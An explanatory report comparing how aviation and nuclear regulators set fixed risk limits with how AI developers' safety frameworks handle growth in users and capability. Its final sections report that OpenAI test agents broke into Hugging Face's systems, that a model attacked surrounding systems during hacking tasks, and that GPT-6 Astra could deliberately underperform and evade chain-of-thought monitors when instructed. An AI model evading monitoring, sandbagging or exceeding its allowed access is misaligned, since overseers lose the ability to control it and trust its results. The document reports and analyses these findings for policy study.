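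Part of the motive was commercial. FlightGlobal recalled that airlines had heard before the 1990s that passengers would turn away if accidents increased as the industry grew. ISHN's *Workplaces can learn from commercial aviation* describes an industry worried about "undue public concern". The word "undue" reflects a real objection to counting total accidents, which is that a passenger deciding whether to fly has reason to care about the risk of that flight, and more flights elsewhere don't change it. But a government is responsible for everyone who flies or lives under a flight path, so for it, 104 extra fatal accidents a year are a loss even if the accident rate is constant.

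The White House commission also did not want cost-benefit analysis to decide safety rules. Government Executive's *Flight Safety Worth the Price* (1997) quotes its recommendation that "cost alone should not become dispositive." The commission feared that, because fatal accidents were already so rare, at fewer than 0.3 per million departures, such analysis could lead the government to regulate too little.

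The industry made considerable progress but seems to have missed the 80% target. Occupational Health & Safety's *Fatal Airplane Crashes Drop 65 Percent* (2007) gives one fatal accident in about 2 million departures for 1997 and one in about 4.5 million for 2007. Those rounded figures imply a fall of 56%, and both that and the headline's 65% are below the target.

Regulators can convert a rate into a count if they know how many departures to expect. The FAA's target for fiscal year 2004 was 0.028 fatal accidents per 100,000 departures, which Defense Daily's *To make an intractable problem go away* equates to no more than three accidents. If traffic had doubled, the same rate would have allowed about six.

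### People in distress among a billion users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated what share of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of serious distress. In the table, the column for 800 million users corresponds to October 2025, when the estimates were made. The column for 1.2 billion applies the same shares to the user count OpenAI reported in December 2026.

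| Possible sign in a given week | Share of users | At 800 million users | At 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

Some people show more than one of these signs, so adding the rows would count them twice. The shares may also have changed since 2025. OpenAI warned that its estimates could change materially as its methods improve and its users' behaviour changes.

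Small measurement errors matter when a system has 1.2 billion users. Suppose 0.05% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, and an automated detector flags all of them but also wrongly flags another 0.02% of all users. The measured share would be 0.07%, an overcount of 240,000 people.

The table counts people in need, most of whom may have received a suitable response. It does not show that ChatGPT caused their distress. OpenAI notes that mental distress exists in every society, so a chatbot with more users will have more users who are already ill. The extra 600,000 people in the suicide row could have been in the same danger without ChatGPT.

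Estimating harm also requires the rate at which the model responds badly. OpenAI estimated that its October 2025 update reduced the rate of responses falling short of its standards for suicide and self-harm by 65%, but it did not give the underlying rate in ordinary use. In a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an automated grader judged the new model compliant 91% of the time, up from 77%. Multiplying the remaining 9% by 1.2 million people would not give a valid estimate of weekly failures, because OpenAI chose test conversations that models tended to handle badly. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says that such error rates do not represent average traffic.

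Even experts disagree about what counts as a failure. The clinicians who reviewed responses for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

The 65% reduction allows a rough comparison over time. If the number of users grows by 50% and everything else stays the same, the number of inadequate responses to people at risk of suicide is 1.5 × 0.35, or about 53% of what it was before the update. The number of users would have to reach about 2.9 times its earlier level to cancel the improvement. So this expansion is probably compatible with fewer inadequate responses in total, provided the improvement has lasted.

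A limit on the share of such conversations that go badly would still not restrict growth. Under a hypothetical limit of 1%, a chatbot could mishandle 12,000 conversations a week, grow until it mishandled 18,000, and still comply. A yearly ceiling would restrict growth, but if it counted only bad responses, it would leave out people whom good responses had guided to help. A regulator would want to know what those people would have done without the chatbot, which is much harder to measure than their number.

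### Limits on accidents that kill many people

An annual total treats a hundred accidents that each kill one person the same as one accident that kills a hundred. Regulators who want to treat large accidents separately often use a frequency-number (F/N) curve. The horizontal axis gives a number of deaths, *N*. The vertical axis usually gives the yearly frequency, *F*, of accidents that kill at least that many people. A regulator draws a limit line on the graph, and a system is acceptable if its curve stays below the line everywhere.

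For example, a line might allow accidents with ten or more deaths once in 1,000 years, those with 100 or more once in 10,000 years, and those with 1,000 or more once in 100,000 years. Each tenfold increase in deaths requires a tenfold reduction in frequency. A stricter regulator could require a hundredfold reduction because it believes that losing a thousand people at once harms a society more than losing them separately.

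More use of the same system raises the curve, because accidents of every size become more frequent. If failures become more harmful, the curve moves to the right. Under the line in the example, making each accident ten times as deadly reduces the margin as much as increasing use tenfold. Under the stricter line, it reduces the margin as much as increasing use a hundredfold.

F/N limits depend on scale, but each one applies to a particular unit. A regulator that limits each factory's risk does not automatically limit the combined risk of ten factories. The word "societal" can also mislead, because a societal risk threshold usually concerns the death of a group of people in a single event, as Koessler and colleagues explain. If a widely used chatbot contributed to 1,000 separate deaths in a year, an F/N limit that started at ten deaths per event would not apply to any of them.

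### Ten developers at 1% each

Suppose ten developers each have a 1% chance per year of causing a particular catastrophe, and each meets a limit of 1%. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one catastrophe occurs is

1 − 0.99^10 = 9.6%

Over ten years at the same level, the chance is 63%. No developer has broken its limit, and none has become more dangerous.

The risks may not be independent, since developers use similar methods and could share an undiscovered flaw. At the extreme, if all ten fail together or not at all, the chance of any catastrophe in a year is 1%, but ten would occur at once. The expected number is 0.1 a year whether or not the risks are correlated. Correlation therefore reduces the expected harm if ten catastrophes would be no worse than one, but not if they would be ten times as bad.

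To keep the total at 1%, ten independent developers would each have to stay below about 0.1%. A company cannot check the total alone, because the total also depends on other companies' systems. Aircraft regulators had the same problem with the systems on a single aircraft. *AMJ 25.1309* notes that nobody can tell whether the overall target has been met until someone analyses all the systems together.

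Koessler and colleagues worry that if a baseline includes competitors' expected systems, each company may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Giving each developer a fixed share of the total avoids this problem, because a competitor's carelessness does not enlarge anyone else's share.

A regulator could copy the Concorde method by choosing a total and dividing it by an assumed number of developers. Equal shares would give a company with a thousand users the same allowance as one with a billion. Shares in proportion to use would be fairer to large companies, but they would have to shrink as the industry grew, or the total would grow with it. New developers cause the same problem. If ten more arrive and each receives the original 0.1%, the total chance rises to about 2% a year, and keeping it at 1% means halving existing companies' allowances.

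## Larger consequences under an unchanged limit: the nuclear precedent

A limit on each system's risk doesn't specify what should happen when one of those systems grows. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a detailed procedure for this, because the owner of a nuclear plant can ask to run an existing reactor at higher power. The reactor then contains more radioactive material, so an accident could release more of it, but the dose limits stay the same. Exposure, in the sense of operating time, also stays the same because there is still one reactor running all year.

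### Three sizes of power uprate

A reactor's licence sets the maximum power at which it may run, and the owner needs the NRC's approval for any increase, called a power uprate. The NRC's *Review Standard for Extended Power Uprates* (2003) distinguishes three sizes of uprate. The smallest, of less than 2%, come from measuring the reactor's power more precisely, so that the owner needs less allowance for error. "Stretch" uprates raise power by up to 7% and generally need no major changes to the plant. Extended uprates are larger and usually require owners to modify major equipment. By 2003 the NRC had approved increases of up to 20%.

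Susquehanna, a two-reactor plant in Pennsylvania, has had power increases of all three sizes, according to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Related to Extended Power Uprate at Susquehanna Steam Electric Station*. The original licences, from 1982 and 1984, allowed each reactor to produce 3,293 megawatts of heat. Increases of 4.5% and 1.4% raised that limit to 3,489. In 2008 the NRC approved a further 13% increase to 3,952, 20% above the original level.

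The review standard, RS-001, applies to extended uprates. NRC staff check that an application is complete and covers each subject in enough detail, then review it against criteria in 13 areas, including materials, electrical systems, operators' performance and accident risk. They judge a plant against its own design basis, meaning the requirements and assumptions behind its design, and don't impose newer criteria on older plants. If they lack confidence in the owner's methods, they can do their own calculations.

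Susquehanna's owner, PPL, applied in October 2006 and had sent 37 more letters of supporting information by the end of January 2008. PPL also asked to calibrate some of the reactor's power monitors half as often, but withdrew the request after NRC staff found the justification insufficient. Reviews may now become quicker. The NRC's *Power Uprate Review Readiness* gives targets of 12 months for an extended uprate, 9 for a stretch uprate and 6 for the smallest kind. According to *Process Improvements for Power Uprate Reviews*, from the industry group NEI, NRC staff expect that most applications will not need a review by the separate committee that advises the agency on reactor safety.

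### More radioactive material, the same dose limits

A reactor at higher power splits more atoms, and the fragments, called fission products, are the main radioactive hazard in an accident. Most of the important ones reach a steady level proportional to power within 60 days. A reactor at 13% higher power therefore has about 13% more of them available for release.

For the accidents that a plant must be designed to withstand, the NRC limits the calculated dose to 25 rem for a person who spends any two hours at the site boundary, and to the same amount for someone who stays at the edge of a larger surrounding zone throughout the release. The limit for people in the control room is 5 rem, which is also what a nuclear worker is allowed in a normal year. The accident limits do not rise with a reactor's power, so a power increase that raises the calculated dose leaves less margin below them.

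PPL calculated Susquehanna's accident doses at 102% of the new power. The most exposed worker doing essential tasks around the plant after a loss of coolant would receive a little less than 4.5 rem, close to the 5 rem limit. In normal operation, the most exposed member of the public would receive about 0.013 rem a year, against a limit of 0.025 rem.

### How much more often accidents may happen

These dose limits don't cover accidents worse than the ones in the plant's design basis. For those, the NRC considers how frequent they are. Regulatory Guide 1.174, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2011), gives the NRC's guidelines for the frequency of core damage, in which the reactor's fuel overheats, and of a "large early release", in which a large amount of radioactive material escapes before emergency measures can protect people nearby.

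| Increase in core damage, per million reactor-years | Increase in large early releases, per million reactor-years | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 | Less than 0.1 | Considers it, usually without a calculation of the total |
| 1 to 10 | 0.1 to 1 | Considers it only if the total is below 100 for core damage and 10 for large early releases |
| More than 10 | More than 1 | Does not normally consider it |

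The permitted increase therefore depends partly on the plant's total risk. A plant with an estimated core-damage frequency of 20 per million reactor-years could ask for an increase of 8, but a plant at 95 could not. If the total appears to be well above 100, the NRC expects the owner to look for ways to reduce it, even when the requested increase is among the smallest. The NRC calls all these figures approximate and examines a request more closely the nearer it is to a boundary.

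A change must also comply with existing regulations, preserve several independent layers of protection, leave sufficient safety margins and be monitored afterwards. The NRC acknowledges that it could have let owners remove any precaution that wasn't essential and whose benefit didn't justify its cost. It instead permits only small increases in risk because risk estimates are uncertain and new safety problems keep appearing even in a mature industry.

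Small increases can add up. The plant at 20 per million could reach 92 through eight successive increases of 9, so the NRC asks owners to track the cumulative effect of their changes. Tracking matters most for increases below 1 per million, because an owner could make many of them without ever having to calculate the plant's total.

### Changes that need no approval

Owners also make many changes that don't alter the licence, such as replacing one type of valve with another. The regulation 10 CFR 50.59 determines which of these need the NRC's approval. It used to require approval for any change that might make an accident more probable or more harmful. In its revised rule, the NRC (1999) concluded that applying this test strictly had burdened the industry without clear safety benefits. Owners now need approval only if the increase in probability or harm is "more than minimal". If the NRC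 considers the increase "significant", it must complete any public hearing before approving the change.

Some commenters wanted owners to be free to increase calculated doses up to the limit. The NRC had rejected this in its proposal because such increases would not be minimal and because it wanted to be able to check the owner's analysis before the change took effect. Most commenters preferred to let each change raise the calculated dose by up to 10% of the difference between that dose and the limit, and others suggested 20%.

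The 10% test appears in draft guidance by the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI, 2011), which represents the industry. The draft also requires that the new dose not exceed the NRC's guideline for that particular accident, which can be a small fraction of the general limit. The draft was an appendix to guidance that most owners followed and that the NRC had endorsed in an earlier edition, according to the NRC (2001).

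Suppose that the calculated dose for an accident is 10 rem and the limit is 25. The margin is 15 rem, so the first change may add 1.5 rem, bringing the dose to 11.5. The margin is then 13.5 rem, and the second change may add 1.35. After *n* such changes the dose is

25 − 15 × 0.9^*n*

| Number of changes | Calculated dose | Remaining margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 rem | 15 rem |
| 1 | 11.5 rem | 13.5 rem |
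| 5 | 16.1 rem | 8.9 rem |
| 10 | 19.8 rem | 5.2 rem |
| 20 | 23.2 rem | 1.8 rem |

The dose never reaches 25 rem, but ten changes nearly double it, and none of them would require approval under the 10% test. The second condition would stop the increases sooner for accidents with a stricter guideline.

The test allows large increases in harm when a system starts far below its limit. If it applied to the invented assistant, which causes $100,000 of harm a month under a $2 million limit, the first change could add $190,000 and nearly triple the harm. Ten changes could raise it to about $1.34 million. A rule of this kind works well for keeping harm under the limit but does little to preserve the previous level of safety.

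An owner might also gain margin just by switching to a calculation method that gives lower doses. The NRC anticipated this and applied the same regulation to changes of method. Otherwise, an owner could revise the analysis first and then conclude that a later change to the plant did not need approval.

### What the Susquehanna review left unchanged

PPL used a computer model to estimate accident risk before and after the 2008 uprate. The model combines the frequency of events that could start an accident, the reliability of the equipment that should stop it, and the chance that operators will respond correctly.

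In the main estimate, PPL left the frequencies of the starting events unchanged. It had checked the systems that would have to work harder and planned to replace or modify parts where necessary. It judged that the existing electrical equipment could handle the extra output, so it did not expect to lose outside power more often. It also left the frequency of pipe breaks unchanged, though it acknowledged that faster flow can wear pipes more quickly.

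PPL likewise expected equipment to fail about as often as before, because most of the hardware changes were upgrades or replacements and no part would run beyond its design rating. One exception was the chance of a relief valve sticking open. PPL raised that estimate by 13.3%, in proportion to power, because the valves might open and close more often.

The NRC staff found these assumptions reasonable as long as equipment stayed within its operating range and PPL carried out the planned modifications. They also relied on PPL's monitoring programmes to detect any deterioration.

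Operators' error rates did rise in the model, because fuel that has been running at higher power gives off more heat after shutdown, which leaves less time to act. In one scenario, the time to reduce the reactor's pressure by hand fell from 25 minutes to 22, and the estimated chance of failing to do so rose from 0.047% to 0.076%. In another, the time to control the water level fell from 18 minutes to 15, and the estimated chance of failure rose from 0.6% to 1%. NRC staff warned against taking such small changes literally, because the underlying models are uncertain, but accepted that the overall effect was small.

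PPL also tested what would happen if some of its assumptions were wrong. These are the results for Unit 1:

| Assumption | Core damage per million reactor-years |
|---|---|
| Before the uprate | 1.76 |
| After the uprate, starting events no more frequent | 1.86 |
| One extra turbine shutdown and one extra loss of feedwater in the first year | 2.29 |
| One extra closure of the main steam valves in the first year | 2.19 |
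| Twice as many pipe breaks and floods from feedwater pipes | 1.94 |
| All of these together | 2.70 |

The main estimate rose by 0.10 per million, a tenth of the threshold below which Regulatory Guide 1.174 calls an increase very small. With all the pessimistic assumptions combined, the increase over the original risk was 0.94 per million, just below that threshold. The estimated increase therefore depended a good deal on the assumption that the frequencies would not change, but the NRC could have approved the uprate even if PPL had been wrong about them to this extent.

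The main estimate of how often large early releases happen rose by only about 0.5%, from 0.172 to 0.173 per million, but it doesn't account for their size. If the harm from a release is proportional to the radioactive material in the reactor, which is only a rough assumption, expected harm from these accidents rose by about 14%. The reactor also produces 13% more heat, so expected harm per unit of energy hardly changed. The NRC applies its dose limits and frequency guidelines separately, so neither gives a figure that combines the frequency and size of releases.

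### Cracked steam dryers at Quad Cities

The Quad Cities plant in Illinois had already shown that an uprate can make equipment fail more often. Each of its two reactors has a steam dryer, a large metal structure that removes water droplets from the steam before it reaches the turbine. After refuelling Unit 2 in March 2002, the owner raised its power by 17.8%. In June a cover plate on the dryer broke loose, and steam swept pieces of the dryer down the main pipe (NRC, 2004).

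The owner installed thicker plates with stronger welds and monitored the reactor more closely. In May 2003 the steam again began carrying too much moisture. The owner reduced power to the old level, but the moisture stayed above normal. An inspection in June found cracks about 90 inches long in another part of the dryer, along with broken braces. The owner concluded that vibration from the higher steam flow had most probably fatigued the metal.

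Unit 1's dryer failed that autumn, also at the higher power. It lost a piece of metal up to about 6.5 by 9 inches, which the owner searched for but could not find. Marks on a pump suggested the piece had passed through it, and the owner concluded the piece was at the bottom of the reactor vessel. Vibration had also damaged a relief valve. The NRC noted that a plant may depend more on relief valves at higher power, so the uprate could have made such a valve both more important and less reliable.

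Three dryer failures in two reactors within two years of an uprate are strong evidence that the higher steam flow was to blame, although industry representatives said that dryers in some plants had cracked early in their operating lives without any uprate. The NRC explained that owners and its own staff had examined major safety equipment in detail and paid less attention to parts without a safety function, such as the dryer. Pieces of a broken dryer can damage parts that do have a safety function, though the NRC considered it very unlikely that loose parts would prevent a safe shutdown.

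The NRC added a note about the Quad Cities failures to RS-001 in December 2003. By the time of the Susquehanna review, PPL planned to replace its dryers and install vibration monitors in Unit 1. NRC staff also calculated the dryers' strength themselves.

### The argument from a fixed limit

A developer that wants to enlarge an AI deployment could use the nuclear precedent to argue that more harm is acceptable under an unchanged limit. The argument has four premises:

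1. The limit marks how much risk people should tolerate.
2. The limit does not depend on how safe the system was before.
3. The estimated risk of the enlarged system is below the limit.
4. Failure rates do not rise.

If all four hold, the enlarged system is acceptable. The third depends on the fourth, because an estimate of future risk includes an estimate of future failures.

A limit may owe more to history than to a judgement about tolerable harm. According to a proposal published by the NRC, the 25 rem limit for the public came from decisions about where to build the earliest reactors and does not reflect current knowledge about radiation and health. The proposal would introduce a voluntary alternative limit of 10 rem for both the public and the control room. A plant with a calculated public dose of 10 rem has 15 rem of margin under the existing limit and none under the alternative.

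A limit with an arbitrary origin may still be strict enough, and it has the advantage of being fixed in advance. This is a good reason to have a limit, but it doesn't show that 25 rem is the right one. Regulators can also change the surrounding rules. The American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* reports that the NRC has proposed giving owners more flexibility to change reactors licensed under its newer regulations. An approval that relies on an unchanged limit is weaker if the rules for measuring or using the margin become looser.

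**Past performance does not matter.** Suppose two plants have calculated doses of 10 and 19 rem, and the owner of the first wants to make a change that would raise its dose to 15. If the regulator refuses because 15 is more than 10, it holds the safer plant to a stricter standard than the other. Owners would then have a reason not to build plants safer than required, since they could never use the extra margin. This is probably the best argument for the second premise.

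However, the people who live near the first plant lose some protection, and the margin may have been protecting them against errors that nobody had found. The NRC compromises by setting limits that don't depend on how safe a plant used to be, while often basing the size of a permitted change on how safe the plant is now. A duty to reduce risk would go further and require both owners to take every reasonable precaution.

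At Susquehanna, uncertainty about some risks was much larger than the estimated effect of the power uprate. PPL put the frequency of core damage from fires at 0.92 per million reactor-years if fire suppression worked as expected, and at 26.7 if it was assumed not to work. NRC staff roughly estimated the risk from earthquakes at less than 20 per million. Adding these to the 1.86 in PPL's main estimate gives a total of up to about 23 with fire suppression, or about 49 without it. Both totals are below the limit of 100, but the difference between them is about 26, compared with the estimated 0.10 added by the uprate.

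NRC staff answered a similar concern about operators' errors by pointing out that a flaw in the model affects the risk estimates both before and after the uprate, so it tends to cancel out in the difference between them. That is often true, but not if the uprate makes the flaw matter more. A model that leaves out dryer vibration has the same gap at both power levels, but the gap may be harmless at the old steam flow and serious at the new one. The staff's second defence was that their approval depended on Susquehanna meeting the ordinary engineering requirements and used the risk estimates only as a further check.

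Quad Cities is a counterexample to the premise that failure rates do not rise, at least for steam dryers. A defender can weaken the premise to allow higher rates as long as they don't push the total risk over the limit. PPL's pessimistic cases support this kind of claim for Susquehanna, since doubling the frequency of pipe breaks barely changed the result. New equipment can also reduce risk. PPL's uprate included a second valve in a cooling system, and in the two more pessimistic fire estimates, the valve slightly more than offset the extra risk from higher power.

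The weaker premise makes the argument more convincing, but it requires an estimate of how much the rates might plausibly rise. PPL could assume one more turbine shutdown or double the frequency of pipe breaks because it already had estimates of both. It could not have tested a type of failure that nobody had thought of. To deal with such a failure, an owner depends on monitoring and on being able to reverse the change. Monitoring at Quad Cities revealed the problem each time, but reducing the power could not repair a cracked dryer.

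Even if all the premises hold, they may not be enough for approval. An owner who proposes a riskier arrangement needs room beneath the limit, but the NRC also expects the owner to describe the arrangement's benefits, which should be in proportion to the added risk.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

AI developers have no agreed equivalent of the 25 rem limit or of the ceiling of 100 core-damage accidents per million reactor-years. If developers choose their own limits, the argument from a fixed limit can justify almost any expansion, because they can set the limit high enough for the expansion to stay under it. A regulator who adopted the 10% rule would have the same difficulty, since nobody can calculate a tenth of the remaining margin without a limit.

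Failure data are also much scarcer for AI. PPL's model used operating experience to estimate failures of pumps and valves, and handbooks and simulator studies to estimate operators' errors. Developers have little data on a new AI model's serious failures, and its predecessor's record may be a poor guide. The nuclear method should work best for frequent, modest harms, because developers can count them.

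The consequences are also harder to predict for AI systems. A reactor at 13% higher power contains about 13% more fission products, which engineers can calculate in advance. No comparable relationship links a model's test scores, or the number of tools it can use, to the harm it could do.

The NRC accepted PPL's unchanged equipment failure rates because the equipment would stay within its operating range. PPL could list the parts it would replace and compare the others with their design ratings. An AI model has no design rating for the difficulty of its tasks or the number of its users, and replacing the model can change the system's behaviour on every task at once.

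Finally, nuclear uprates are much smaller steps than AI developers may take. Susquehanna's power grew by 20% in about 25 years, and Quad Cities had trouble after a single increase of 17.8%. AI developers may increase use tenfold, as in the invented example, and change the model at the same time. Even if every nuclear uprate had gone well, that would be little evidence that failure rates stay the same through a change that large.

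## Capability thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

Without an agreed limit on risk, most AI developers judge a more capable model by testing what it can do. Twelve companies have published safety frameworks, which are policies for managing catastrophic risks from their models, according to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The capability thresholds in these frameworks describe dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon. OpenAI and Meta call their thresholds "High" and "Critical", and Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels".

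### Why developers measure capability instead of risk

A developer can test a model's abilities before release, but it has no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate how often they happen. Older industries became safer partly by learning from accidents. Stelling and colleagues doubt that AI companies can rely on this, because the first accident might be irreversible.

A company can still use a model's capabilities as a measure of risk if it works backwards from a fixed limit on risk, as Koessler and colleagues described. In the method that Stelling and colleagues use as their benchmark, the company also works out how effective its safeguards must be to keep the residual risk below that limit.

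Suppose a company will accept a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that somebody uses its model for a catastrophic cyberattack. It estimates that a new model would raise the chance to 1 in 100 without safeguards, so the safeguards have to remove 99% of the risk. If the numbers of users and would-be attackers then both double, the chance without safeguards is about 2 in 100 and the safeguards have to remove 99.5%. The model's ability is the same in both cases, so the company could not tell from a test of ability alone that the safeguards need to improve.

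Developers mostly don't set a numerical limit on the risk they accept. All twelve companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they accept, and they often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Without a figure such as 1 in 10,000, a company cannot calculate how much its safeguards must improve when its user base doubles.

The frameworks also cover only the largest harms. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks an ability most closely if five conditions hold:

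1. There is a plausible route from the ability to severe harm.
2. Tests can measure the ability.
3. The harm would reach the level that OpenAI defines as severe.
4. Nobody could achieve the same result with existing tools, such as those of 2021.
5. The harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

Meta uses four similar conditions in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. Meta acknowledges that some catastrophic harms, such as those that build up gradually, may not meet them, and leaves those harms to its other safety processes.

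The invented assistant therefore falls outside both frameworks. Even after both enlargements, it causes $4 million of harm a month, and at that rate it would take more than 2,000 years to cause $100 billion. With a hundred times as many users it would take about 20 years, but the harm would still consist of many separate mistakes that people could mostly repair.

### What OpenAI and Meta require

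OpenAI released version 2 of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. In August 2026, it promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to "evolve" the framework, and in late September it was still working on rules for documenting the safety of training runs. OpenAI listed no new version on its *Safety* news page between 7 October and 9 November, so version 2 seems to remain in force, with newer rules on training and monitoring added to it.

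| | OpenAI, version 2 | Meta, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| High threshold | The model significantly increases existing routes to severe harm | Deployment could substantially contribute to a catastrophic scenario |
| Critical threshold | The model opens a new kind of route to severe harm, without precedent | Further development could substantially contribute to such a scenario, or the model would uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment |
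| What prompts an assessment | Development and each deployment that the framework covers | A new model trained from scratch, a large rise in training compute, or new tools or types of input that materially increase relevant abilities |
| Safeguards at High | Security during development, and usually protection against misuse before release | Tighter control of the model's weights, and tested safeguards before release |
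| Safeguards at Critical | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Development only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels" |
| Who decides | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group and under the oversight of a board committee | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk |
| Acceptable residual risk | Risk of severe harm "sufficiently minimized" | The risk of a "moderate or lower" model, one that could not substantially contribute to a catastrophic scenario |

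None of these thresholds specifies a number of users, agents or tasks. OpenAI comes closest in two places. A model that reaches High in cybersecurity needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before "large-scale internal deployment", though OpenAI does not quantify "large-scale". A model reaches High in AI self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. That effect depends on both how good the model is and how much the researchers use it.

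Meta considers how it plans to deploy a model, from internal use to releasing the weights. It may first offer the model to a small percentage of users. If the model is likely to be more capable in the relevant areas than earlier ones, Meta does a preliminary assessment before this limited release. It publishes a full report in connection with the general release, so expanding the audience can lead to a fuller assessment at that point. After the general release, Meta's listed triggers for reassessment do not include growth from 100 million to a billion users. Meta could still choose to reassess, since it promises to update a report after any change that materially alters its earlier assessment, such as a major incident or a switch to an open release.

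The list includes new tools only if they materially increase abilities in the areas the framework covers. A payment tool that quadrupled the cost of the hypothetical assistant's mistakes would probably not qualify. Meta presumes that smaller modifications leave a model's risk level unchanged.

At Meta and OpenAI, the people who approve a release work for the company. Meta's Chief AI Officer oversees the evaluations, assigns the risk level jointly with the Director of Alignment and Risk, and approves deployment. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risk in July, which OpenAI denied (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

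### What the test scores mean

Outsiders can't easily check whether a risk has been "sufficiently minimized". The review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises version 2 for mostly not stating how much assurance safeguards must provide, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Meta's standard is easier to criticise because it includes some figures.

For cyberattacks, Meta starts with simple hacking challenges and gives a model ten attempts at each. If the model solves at least 75% of the challenges in any category, Meta provisionally rates it High and moves on to realistic attacks on defended networks. If every challenge were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a model would need only a 13% chance of success per attempt to reach that score, since 1 − 0.87^10 is about 75%. The test therefore accounts for one attacker trying repeatedly, but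 not for the number of attackers.

For biological weapons, Meta gives an illustrative criterion based on a set of test requests called BioTIER. A model rated above "moderate or lower" must refuse or respond safely at least 80% of the time. When the requests use adversarial attacks (techniques for tricking a model into answering), the minimum is 40%. A model at that minimum could give unsafe answers to 60% of such requests. At that rate, someone who made five independent attempts would have a 99% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer.

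These figures probably overstate the danger. Attempts are rarely independent, because a model that refuses a request once will often refuse it again, and someone who gets an unsafe answer still has much more to do before they have a weapon. Meta also says that it may raise the minimum refusal rate for more capable models or riskier deployments. But a refusal rate, like any limit per use, doesn't account for the number of requests.

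### GPT-6 Astra: Critical, but released

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model involved. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). A basic weakness of capability thresholds is that underestimating a model's ability can leave it without a safeguard that applies only above a certain level of ability.

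On 7 August OpenAI concluded that a different model, GPT-6 Astra, might have reached Critical, its highest threshold, in cybersecurity, and on 1 September it confirmed this in *Path to Astra* (2026). A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

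Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. All were in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws during the test. Working with experts, it also took control of a computer through a protected browser and gained full administrator rights on a protected operating system.

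Version 2 requires OpenAI to halt development at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards. In practice, OpenAI halted only part of its development. After the Hugging Face incident, it paused certain training runs, including some for Astra, for two weeks, and then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It held back larger runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted the largest on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical.

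OpenAI can argue that it complied. It only suspected that Astra was Critical until it confirmed the rating, and it strengthened its controls before restarting the large run. It also paused some work before the rating was final, which the rule's wording may not have required. But OpenAI decides both when a model has reached the threshold and when the safeguards are adequate, so an outsider would find it hard to show that it broke the rule.

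OpenAI concluded that the new safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Much of its published evidence compares Astra with Sol:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to attack surrounding systems when given very hard hacking tasks, without production safeguards | 56% | 0% |
| Flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks | Baseline | About half as many |

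In the jailbreak tests, the share of requests that got past the model's own refusals fell from 41% for Sol to 8.5% for Astra. If five times as many people tried these techniques on Astra, about the same number would get past the refusals, and each could do more damage because Astra is more capable. OpenAI's other defences, including automated detectors and stricter treatment of accounts it considers risky, should stop some of these attempts.

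The number of users did affect the decision about Astra's most dangerous functions. OpenAI initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the restriction would also prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own security flaws. Access to everything else was to widen quickly. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that selected organisations would get Astra first, and ChatGPT's paying customers and outside developers would follow "in the coming days". Neither *Path to Astra* nor the *Safety overview* (2026) that OpenAI published at launch sets a limit on total users or total expected harm.

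Detectors inspect Astra's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated checks. OpenAI estimated that its internal version of this system adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitors. This cost grows with use, unlike the fixed cost of the invented assistant's second check.

Monitoring may also be less reliable for Astra than for Sol. It relies partly on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, and OpenAI found that Astra is better at controlling what it writes there. When testers instructed it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes evaded monitoring during sabotage tasks. OpenAI took the trend seriously but released Astra anyway, noting that it is less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions. That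 could be a reasonable trade, but the "sufficiently minimized" criterion does not specify how much better a model must behave to make up for less reliable monitoring.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5

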